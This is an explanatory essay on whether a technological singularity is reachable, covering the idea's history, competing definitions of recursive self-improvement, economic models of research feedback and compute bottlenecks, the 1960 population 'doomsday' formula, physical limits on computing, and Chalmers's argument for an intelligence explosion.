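# Whether the Singularity Can Be Reached, and What It Would Mean to Be Close

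## What do people mean by the singularity?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machines that improve machines make technological progress too fast for people to predict or follow. The idea dates from the 1950s. Mathematicians, novelists, economists and AI researchers have since used the word for rather different events.

Forecasts about the singularity are often loose, such as the forecast that computing will have reached it or be close to it by 2040. To judge that forecast in 2040, someone would have to know which event the forecaster meant and what people could observe if it had happened. "Close" is also ambiguous, since it might mean that the event is only a few years off or that machines already have most of the abilities it requires. If the event never comes, there is no date to count back from, and a sceptic who thinks no such point exists could look at the same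 computers as the forecaster and deny that they were close to anything.

### Origins

The word entered the discussion through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing. In *John von Neumann* (1958), published the year after von Neumann's death, Ulam recalled that they had discussed the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam gave the conversation one sentence in a long memorial article and did not put it in quotation marks, so the wording may be his own rather than von Neumann's. The sentence is about technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines.

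The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declined to guess on what principles. He thought the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many later quotations leave out that condition. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the argument to a 1959 paper by Good, and the broader worry that thinking machines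 would soon outstrip people to Alan Turing in 1951.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge did the most to establish the current use of the word, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and only one of them was a computer that "wakes up". The others were large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued that once such an intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time. He called the result a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

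Vinge noted that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. He also listed signs he expected to see beforehand, which few later forecasters have done. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas to become commonplace ever sooner. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would manage to automate the design work that kept it rising. He predicted the singularity would happen between 2005 and 2030.

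In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued from history that progress keeps speeding up because each stage of evolution, first biological and then technological, provides the tools for the next. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. The ten decades of the twenty-first century would then run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the rate in 2000. Together they would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate, which is the figure he gave for the century. Kurzweil defines the singularity as change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

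### Accelerating change, a horizon and an explosion

By 2007 people were conflating these ideas. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three claims that people called "the singularity", each with a modest and a strong version.

Kurzweil claims that technological change accelerates because each advance helps produce the next. On this view, people who expect the next thirty years to bring only as much change as the last thirty will be wrong. The strong version of the claim is that change follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to date future inventions with fair precision.

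Vinge described the singularity as a prediction horizon, beyond which minds smarter than ours will make a future stranger than we can picture. In the strong version of this claim, we can predict nothing about that future. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. But a spectator who could not foresee a single move might still have predicted that Deep Blue would win, so the strong version is overstated. Kurzweil also rejected the strong version, and thought people could already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

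Yudkowsky shares Good's claim of an intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions support one another while the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 requires assuming that a world run by superior minds is predictable and that those minds will not make chips improve any faster.

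Any of the three could hold without the other two:

- Suppose that chips, batteries and medicines improve by a fixed percentage every year for a century, with human researchers doing the work. Each year brings more change than the last, yet forecasters can read the next decade off a graph, and no machine designs its successor.
- Suppose instead that a company builds one AI that reasons far better than any person, and that this AI finds no way to build a better one. Its plans would be opaque to people, while technology in general moved at its usual pace.
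- An explosion, for its part, could begin after decades of stagnation, because Good's argument does not rest on any historical trend. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise define it only by what follows human-level AI: a fairly rapid chain of events leading to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole.

An explosion could also be predictable in outline. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quoted definitions from Good onwards, includes one from 2008 by the economist Robin Hanson. He expected the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, to double in between a week and a month. That would be an enormous break with the past, but people could check the predicted doubling time.

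Evidence for one of these claims may therefore have little bearing on the others. A century of falling computer prices supports the claim of accelerating change, but it does not show that an AI could design a better AI, let alone that the process would be self-reinforcing.

### The singularity in mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often because its value grows towards infinity. Kurzweil gave the standard example, a constant divided by a number that approaches zero. Written as a function of time, this is 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a fixed future date. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks and the value climbs. At T, the function has no value because the denominator is zero.

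The table compares such a curve, multiplied by 8 so that it starts at 1, with exponential growth that doubles every four years.

| Years left before T | 8/(T − t) | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 3.4 |
| ½ | 16 | 3.7 |
| 0 | no value | 4 |

These figures show no difference between the two curves over the first four years. After that, the left-hand curve doubles in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to eight years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before T. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level already reached. Under exponential growth, the doubling time is constant, so the quantity eventually passes any finite level but never becomes infinite.

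Kurzweil described the singularity as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth" and conceded that growth rates would stay finite. But an exponential curve has no such phase. On an ordinary graph it looks nearly vertical at the right-hand edge, whatever year the graph stops at, so the curve alone can't be used to date the singularity. A 2019 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which Cunningham quotes, distinguishes growth whose rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment from growth that reaches infinite output in finite time.

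A hyperbolic growth curve has a singularity in the mathematician's sense because it goes to infinity at a finite date, T. No physical quantity can become infinite, so even if such a curve fits the data, it must stop describing the world by T. Growth might level off well before then, or it might first change the world beyond recognition. David Roodman, who fitted such a curve to the history of world output, wrote of the explosion it implied: "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big."

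### What counts as recursive self-improvement

In AI, the feedback that might produce such growth is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Everyone who uses the term means that better AI leads to better AI development, but METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found three different usages. Some people apply the term to any feedback at all, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only to AI developing AI with no human help. The METR researchers therefore stopped using RSI as a technical term, and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

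The weak and strong senses of recursive self-improvement (RSI) are easy to confuse. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI "contributing to" faster AI research, which is the weak sense, and then quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, on a system that people could tell to make a better version of itself and that would do so "completely autonomously". Clark has distinguished a "prosaic" RSI, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds, from a "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI designs its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro in June 2026, uses the term only for the maximalist case and states that "we are not there yet". On the loosest usage, RSI had already begun, since Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was by then writing most of the company's code. The term "full RSI" avoids this ambiguity because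 it means that AI develops better AI without human researchers.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra, also in Cunningham's collection, describes three milestones between a helpful assistant and full RSI by asking what would happen if the people, or the machines, left a given field of work. At "adequacy", the machines could barely keep producing something on their own. At "parity", losing the machines would slow progress more than losing all the people. At "supremacy", the work would go better without the people. Observers could honestly disagree about whether a laboratory that was past adequacy but far short of supremacy had achieved RSI.

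People also disagree about what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points out that Yudkowsky originally meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. Companies now describe AI systems working as researchers to build a separate, better model, much as human researchers do. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls the first kind "hard" RSI and the second "easy" RSI. Hard RSI requires a system to redesign itself while keeping its memories and goals, and Lermen notes that current systems have no special insight into their own workings. Easy RSI doesn't require that insight, so evidence that AI is good at research applies first to easy RSI.

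The loop can also involve more than software. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion that better software alone could drive, one that also needs AI to design better chips, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. Software can be changed quickly, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

Programs that revise their own answers are at the small end of the range. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and complained that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are used for very different ambitions. They sort the work by what the system improves and by how involved people remain. The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites their survey for the point that every self-improvement loop relies on some signal to stand in for human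 judgement. A program that tries to make code run faster can use the running time as its signal, but there is no comparable measure for deciding which research question is worth a year's work.

### Milestones and measures

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills in that work in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A system that outdid the best physicist, diplomat and novelist would qualify, but Deep Blue does not because it could only play chess.

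Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar and less clearly defined. It usually means AI that can handle roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks, so that one system could both keep a firm's accounts and plan a chemistry experiment. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes that definitions differ on whether AGI must match people or exceed them, and on whether physical tasks count. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, dismissed the term as little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

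An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR's main version uses 50%. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Claude Opus 3 could handle software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour tasks two years later. The AI's own running time may differ from 12 hours, and it fails half of the tasks of that length.

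A capability index combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, into one score. Researchers want one because a single test stops distinguishing between models once they score near the maximum. On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, models went from low single-digit scores to near the maximum in two years. If two models both get full marks on an old test but score 30% and 60% on a harder one, an index can still rank them. Two such indexes are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and Anthropic's version of it, the AECI.

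The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progresses with AI's help than it would without it. If AI helps a laboratory make two years' worth of progress in one, the speed-up is 2. People often confuse this with the speed-up of one worker or one task. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a true eightfold gain in coding would not make research eight times faster. If a 100-day project consists of 50 days of writing code and 50 days of waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, coding eight times faster would shorten it to about 56 days, a speed-up of 1.8. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would still take 50 days.

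## Under what conditions would self-improvement run away?

A loop in which AI improves AI runs away only if each improvement speeds up the search for the next one by more than the search gets harder. Researchers once thought they had found such a loop in world population, but the curve they fitted to it became infinite on a date that has now passed.

### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

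N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that N is almost exactly a constant divided by the time remaining. Growth is therefore hyperbolic, and N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026.

The paper gave a reason to expect this shape. Crowding slows the growth of most species because animals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so the paper supposed that a larger population might protect itself better against nature and grow faster. The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7%. The paper calculated that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his own day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's own margin was five and a half years either way.

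For decades the population kept up with the formula. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by Willms, notes that the population was still keeping up in 1994, about halfway to the date. According to the online article *End of the world in 2026?*, the population fell below the curve around 2000. The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when the actual population was just under 8 billion.

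The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction much earlier than the total population did. The formula implied growth of 3% a year in 1994, but the actual rate was about 1.5%, down from a peak of about 2% in the late 1960s. The total still matched the formula only because earlier growth had been faster than the formula required.

The formula's good fit to the past did not establish the date, because it could not show that the loop would keep working. The formula assumes that more people always means faster growth per head. That link broke as countries grew richer and parents chose to have fewer children. According to the article on the formula, the problem is instead that it sets no limit on resources. The data did not settle the date either, since a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well according to the same article. Run backwards, the 1960 formula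 puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### When AI does the research

For AI, then, the strength of the loop matters more than the shape of any past curve. Economists usually describe it with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply the model to software:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

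A is the efficiency of the software. If A doubles, the same result takes half as much computing power. R is research effort, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is probably lower than 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate a given team can achieve.

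Suppose first that people do the research and that both effort and efficiency grow at steady rates. The growth rate of A stays constant only if R^λ and A^β rise at the same rate, which means efficiency must grow λ/β times as fast as effort. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. Under steady growth, cumulative effort (all the research done so far) rises at the same rate as yearly effort, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. In a field where r is 0.5, researchers must quadruple their cumulative effort to double efficiency.

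Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R is proportional to A. Putting this into the formula gives:

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. If the two are equal, r is 1 and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and each gain takes longer than the last, even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

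For example, if λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.71 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Time to reach 2 times the efficiency | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 32 times | 17 months | 2.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 20 months | 5 years | 27 years |
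| 1 million times | 20 months | 10 years | 550 years |

At r = 2, successive doublings take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and so on. The infinite series sums to 6/(1 − 0.71), or about 20 months. At r = 0.7, progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes more than seven years.

If r is 1.1, the series still has a finite sum, but it is about eight years rather than 20 months. With r = 2 and λ = 0.5, the doublings fit into about 38 months. In this model, whether growth runs away depends only on r, but its speed depends on both r and λ. The formula must fail before its end date, as the population formula did, but it might first hold for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency on the same chips.

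### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. In the table, reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error, and its data measure how much practice a program needs. SAT solvers handle a standard class of logic problems, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints. Stockfish is a chess program.

| Field | Data on efficiency | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
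|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 90% range 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 90% range 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 90% range 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 90% range 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish | 255 measurements, 2013–2024 | 0.825 | Standard error 0.15 |

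Four of the five estimates are above 1, but there is very little evidence for those four. Each uses a single average rate of improvement and measures effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject. Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and its data are among the weakest. Its two-year doubling time comes from combining a remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

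Stockfish has by far the best data, because its developers publish their results and log how many tests they run each day. Its estimated r is below 1, but the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by the growth rate of testing (23%) gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full statistical model. For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and colleagues put r at about 0.25, but they could not show from the data that the number of researchers affected productivity.

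The author counts leave out an important input, the computing power AI researchers have for experiments, which has kept growing. Estimating r from the number of people alone would make it look too high, because some of the progress came from experiments that the added computing power made possible.

Later work has not narrowed the range much. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, takes its central value of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues and allows for about a tenfold uncertainty in one of the two exponents used to calculate it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate roughly 1 for AI itself. They assume that AI training efficiency and research effort, which in their model includes computing power as well as people, both tripled each year.

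The estimate of 1 comes from dividing growth rates, the same shortcut that gave a wrong answer for Stockfish. The shortcut is safer when both rates have been steady, and Cunningham and colleagues argue that AI's past progress was steady enough. But the result depends on which growth rate is used. They also list a 2026 estimate that efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold a year, which would put r at about 2.1 if effort is still tripling. Effort may now be growing faster than that, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

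### When computing power runs short

In the simple model, research needs only researchers, but AI research also needs computing power to test ideas. A laboratory that added a million AI researchers but no chips could not run proportionally more experiments.

Any part of research that AI cannot speed up limits how fast the whole can go. Faster coding, for example, does not shorten the days spent waiting for experiments. Suppose AI speeds up nine tenths of the work by a factor of s and does not speed up the rest. A one-year project then takes 0.1 + 0.9/s years, so research can never go more than ten times as fast, however large s is.

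Even when r is 2, this cap turns a runaway into a temporary burst of faster growth. If s rises in step with A in the earlier example, where λ = 1, the growth rate climbs at first, as before. It peaks at 1.7 times its starting value, when the software is nine times as efficient. After that, ideas keep getting harder to find while research can hardly go any faster, and growth is back to its original rate by the time efficiency has risen 81-fold.

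The burst could still be large. If only a hundredth of the work cannot be sped up, the growth rate peaks at about five times its starting value, when the software is about a hundred times as efficient as it was at the start. The maximum speed-up can also rise, from ten times to twenty, if AI learns to do half of the remaining tenth of the work.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory that keeps its costs down will raise its ratio of computing power to researchers by σ%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what happens if AI can fully replace human researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed:

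- If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for missing experiments. Growth runs away if r is above 1, just as it does without a limit on computing power.
- If σ is exactly 1, computing power keeps a constant weight in research, and growth runs away if r multiplied by the weight of researchers is above 1. If the two inputs count equally, r must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, the supply of computing power puts a ceiling on research effort. (In the example with the stubborn tenth, σ is 0.5.) Growth can then run away only if β is negative, so that ideas become easier to find as software improves.

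Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. The Stockfish data support this view, with an estimated β of about 0.48.

People who expect σ to be high argue that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully and learn more from small models. Others argue that some ideas work in a small model but fail in a large one, so someone eventually has to run the large test.

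Whitfill and Wu tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The laboratories responded by using far more of it per employee, and wages fell as a share of research costs. On this reading σ is about 2.6, which would mean computing power can replace researchers quite easily.

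But the largest models also grew, so experiments on nearly full-sized models became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of these experiments as the input instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at about zero. In that case, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments rises too.

The same 27 yearly observations support either a possible explosion or none, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data on raw computing power are somewhat better. Yet if that version were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result, and it reversed it. Both versions also assume that every laboratory used one third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. Both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time, though a different but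 constant ratio would not affect them.

### Self-sustaining acceleration

The simple model assumes that AI has already taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and ask how strong the feedback must be at any stage, including one where people still do much of the work. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without more human researchers, more chips or any other outside input. They define an intelligence explosion as the stronger case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

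These definitions separate acceleration from full RSI. AI could take over all research and still fail to accelerate progress, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises too fast. Good did not address this possibility when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Conversely, strong enough feedback could sustain an acceleration while people were still involved in the research.

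In the paper's basic model, more efficient algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps find it. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Elasticities multiply along a chain of links and add up where two chains lead to the same result. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in efficiency, through both chains together, raises the rate at which efficiency improves by more than 1%. For example, if 1% more efficiency directly raises that rate by 0.5%, the chain through more capable AI has to add more than 0.5%.

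The paper rearranges this condition into a product of three numbers that researchers can try to measure separately:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The first number is the same r as before. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers grows in step with efficiency, the other two numbers multiply to 1, so the condition is that r is above 1. If AI helps with only a small part of the research, the second number is small and r has to be correspondingly larger.

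Any of the three numbers can change over time, so an acceleration can start and then fade. Suppose that training a model consists of two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process needs very few resources, the other accounts for nearly all of the total, and improving the first one further hardly matters. Some components also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

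Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. The result for the agents comes from a single run, but it suggests that many copies of an AI may soon exhaust the easy ideas.

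New algorithms may also need ever larger training runs to be useful. The paper cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that algorithmic progress has made the first and largest stage of training 2.5 times as efficient each year for the biggest models, but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones. If gains from algorithms inherently depend on scale, better algorithms would eventually stop helping a laboratory whose supply of chips had stopped growing. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. With a fixed number of chips, people or AIs might look for and find algorithms that don't need larger training runs.

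An acceleration could also remain narrow. The loop only requires AI to get better at improving AI, where a program can often check the result. AI might therefore improve rapidly at writing algorithms, and at mathematics or software in general, while progressing slowly on tasks that are harder to grade. That would meet the paper's condition without producing the across-the-board change that most people mean by the singularity. According to the paper, a narrow system might also discover something general, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly spread the gains to other tasks.

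### Loops through the economy

The analysis so far assumes a fixed supply of chips. But more capable AI earns more money, and AI companies spend it on chips and data, which make AI more capable still. When Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback, the strength of the economic loops adds to that of the research loop, and acceleration requires only that the sum be above 1. Two loops that would each die out alone could therefore keep each other going. The economic loops are slower, because customers have to adopt the technology and someone has to build the data centres.

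Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyse such combinations in general. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they automate all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, so the stubborn tenth would have to keep shrinking. The six-year estimate also depends on the full automation of software research, which the simulation assumes rather than predicts.

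### How close the feedback is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into their three-part condition, leaving out the economic loops. They set r to 1, measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimate from past models that the response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each additional ECI point must then raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so on these numbers the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

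The best available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. According to the paper, even this is very likely too high, because the staff were judging their own work and research also depends on computing power that AI does not supply.

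The gap between 9% and 15% is not a safe margin, though. The 9% is an average, and the authors expect the effect of each point to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. If r were 2.1, as the estimate of tenfold yearly progress implies, the threshold would be about 7% per point.

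In their summary for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call these estimates very loose and a first draft. They are least sure about how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable. They see reasons to expect an acceleration to fizzle out, but they find none of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

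## What are the strongest reasons to think it cannot be reached?

The infinite growth of a mathematical singularity is physically impossible, but few people who forecast a singularity mean that. The practical question is how many times capability could double before something stopped the growth, and how quickly it could double each time.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives an example that separates the two. Suppose a machine takes two years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. The next generation takes one year, the one after it six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. After 20 generations, the machines are about 6.7 times as intelligent as the first one, but they have only a minute to design, build and test their successor. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the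 infinite version. But he thinks it unlikely that human minds are close to the physical limits, so machines could still far surpass people before the improvements stopped.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) points to the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. Growth can become infinite at a fixed date only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a model can never take less than a week, no such date exists. Progress could still be faster than exponential, because each week might multiply capability by more than the week before. A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite growth, but very little of what forecasters have in mind.

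### How much room physics leaves

The most basic limit is the minimum energy that computing requires. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, a chip that companies used to train many AI models in 2023 and 2024, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit arithmetic operation, some 250 million times as much. Such an operation erases roughly a thousand bits, so the chip uses roughly 250,000 times the minimum energy, which leaves room for about 18 doublings in efficiency.

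Conventional transistors will stop well short of that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then, which is between seven and eight doublings. Going further would take a different kind of hardware.

All of this energy turns into heat. An H100 gives off up to 700 watts from about eight square centimetres of silicon, roughly ten times as much per square centimetre as a kitchen hotplate. Engineers can fit more computing into a small space by stacking chips, but this makes the heat harder to remove.

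The electricity supply is also limited. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. If AI took the entire supply, it would have less than 70 times what those data centres used, or about six doublings. With the gains from more efficient chips, that makes about 14 doublings of computing power. New power stations would allow more, since the sunlight that reaches the ground carries over 20,000 times as much power as the world's electricity supply. But power stations take years to build, and so do factories for advanced chips, which can cost more than $10 billion each.

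In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) expects any route to better AI to run into obstacles of this kind. His example is Moore's law, which has slowed partly because of heat, the cost of factories and the size of atoms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The Singularity Is Far* that even Kurzweil expects his curves to level off at fundamental limits. Aaronson doubts that the trends will last that long.

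Physical limits would cap a run of self-improvement and slow its later stages, but they would not prevent one. Fourteen doublings multiply computing power by more than 10,000, and better software would add an unknown amount. The human brain shows that physics allows human-level intelligence on about 20 watts, a small fraction of what one H100 GPU uses.

### Chalmers's argument

If physics leaves room, the next question is whether machines would have the ability to use it. Chalmers reconstructed Good's argument so that a sceptic has to say which step fails:

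1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step of Chalmers's argument holds only in the absence of "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next system. He also uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if progress never felt like an explosion to anyone.

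For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at better than even, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence.

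The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods leave no obvious room for improvement. For example, a perfect simulation of a brain is only as clever as the brain. But with machine learning, researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. A sceptic could reply that human intelligence is already at or near the maximum. Chalmers finds that implausible, because it would be a coincidence if evolution had just reached it.

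The third premise is the weakest. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations give a hundredfold gain. But if the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the total never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

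Chalmers supports the thesis by pointing out that Alan Turing was not vastly more able than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many generations. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. These objections succeed against the example, but settling whether the thesis is true of AI research would take evidence from that field.

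Chalmers says his argument can work even if intelligence is not a single quantity. It needs only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Programming skill might grow explosively and raise scientific skill with it, while wisdom or happiness lagged behind.

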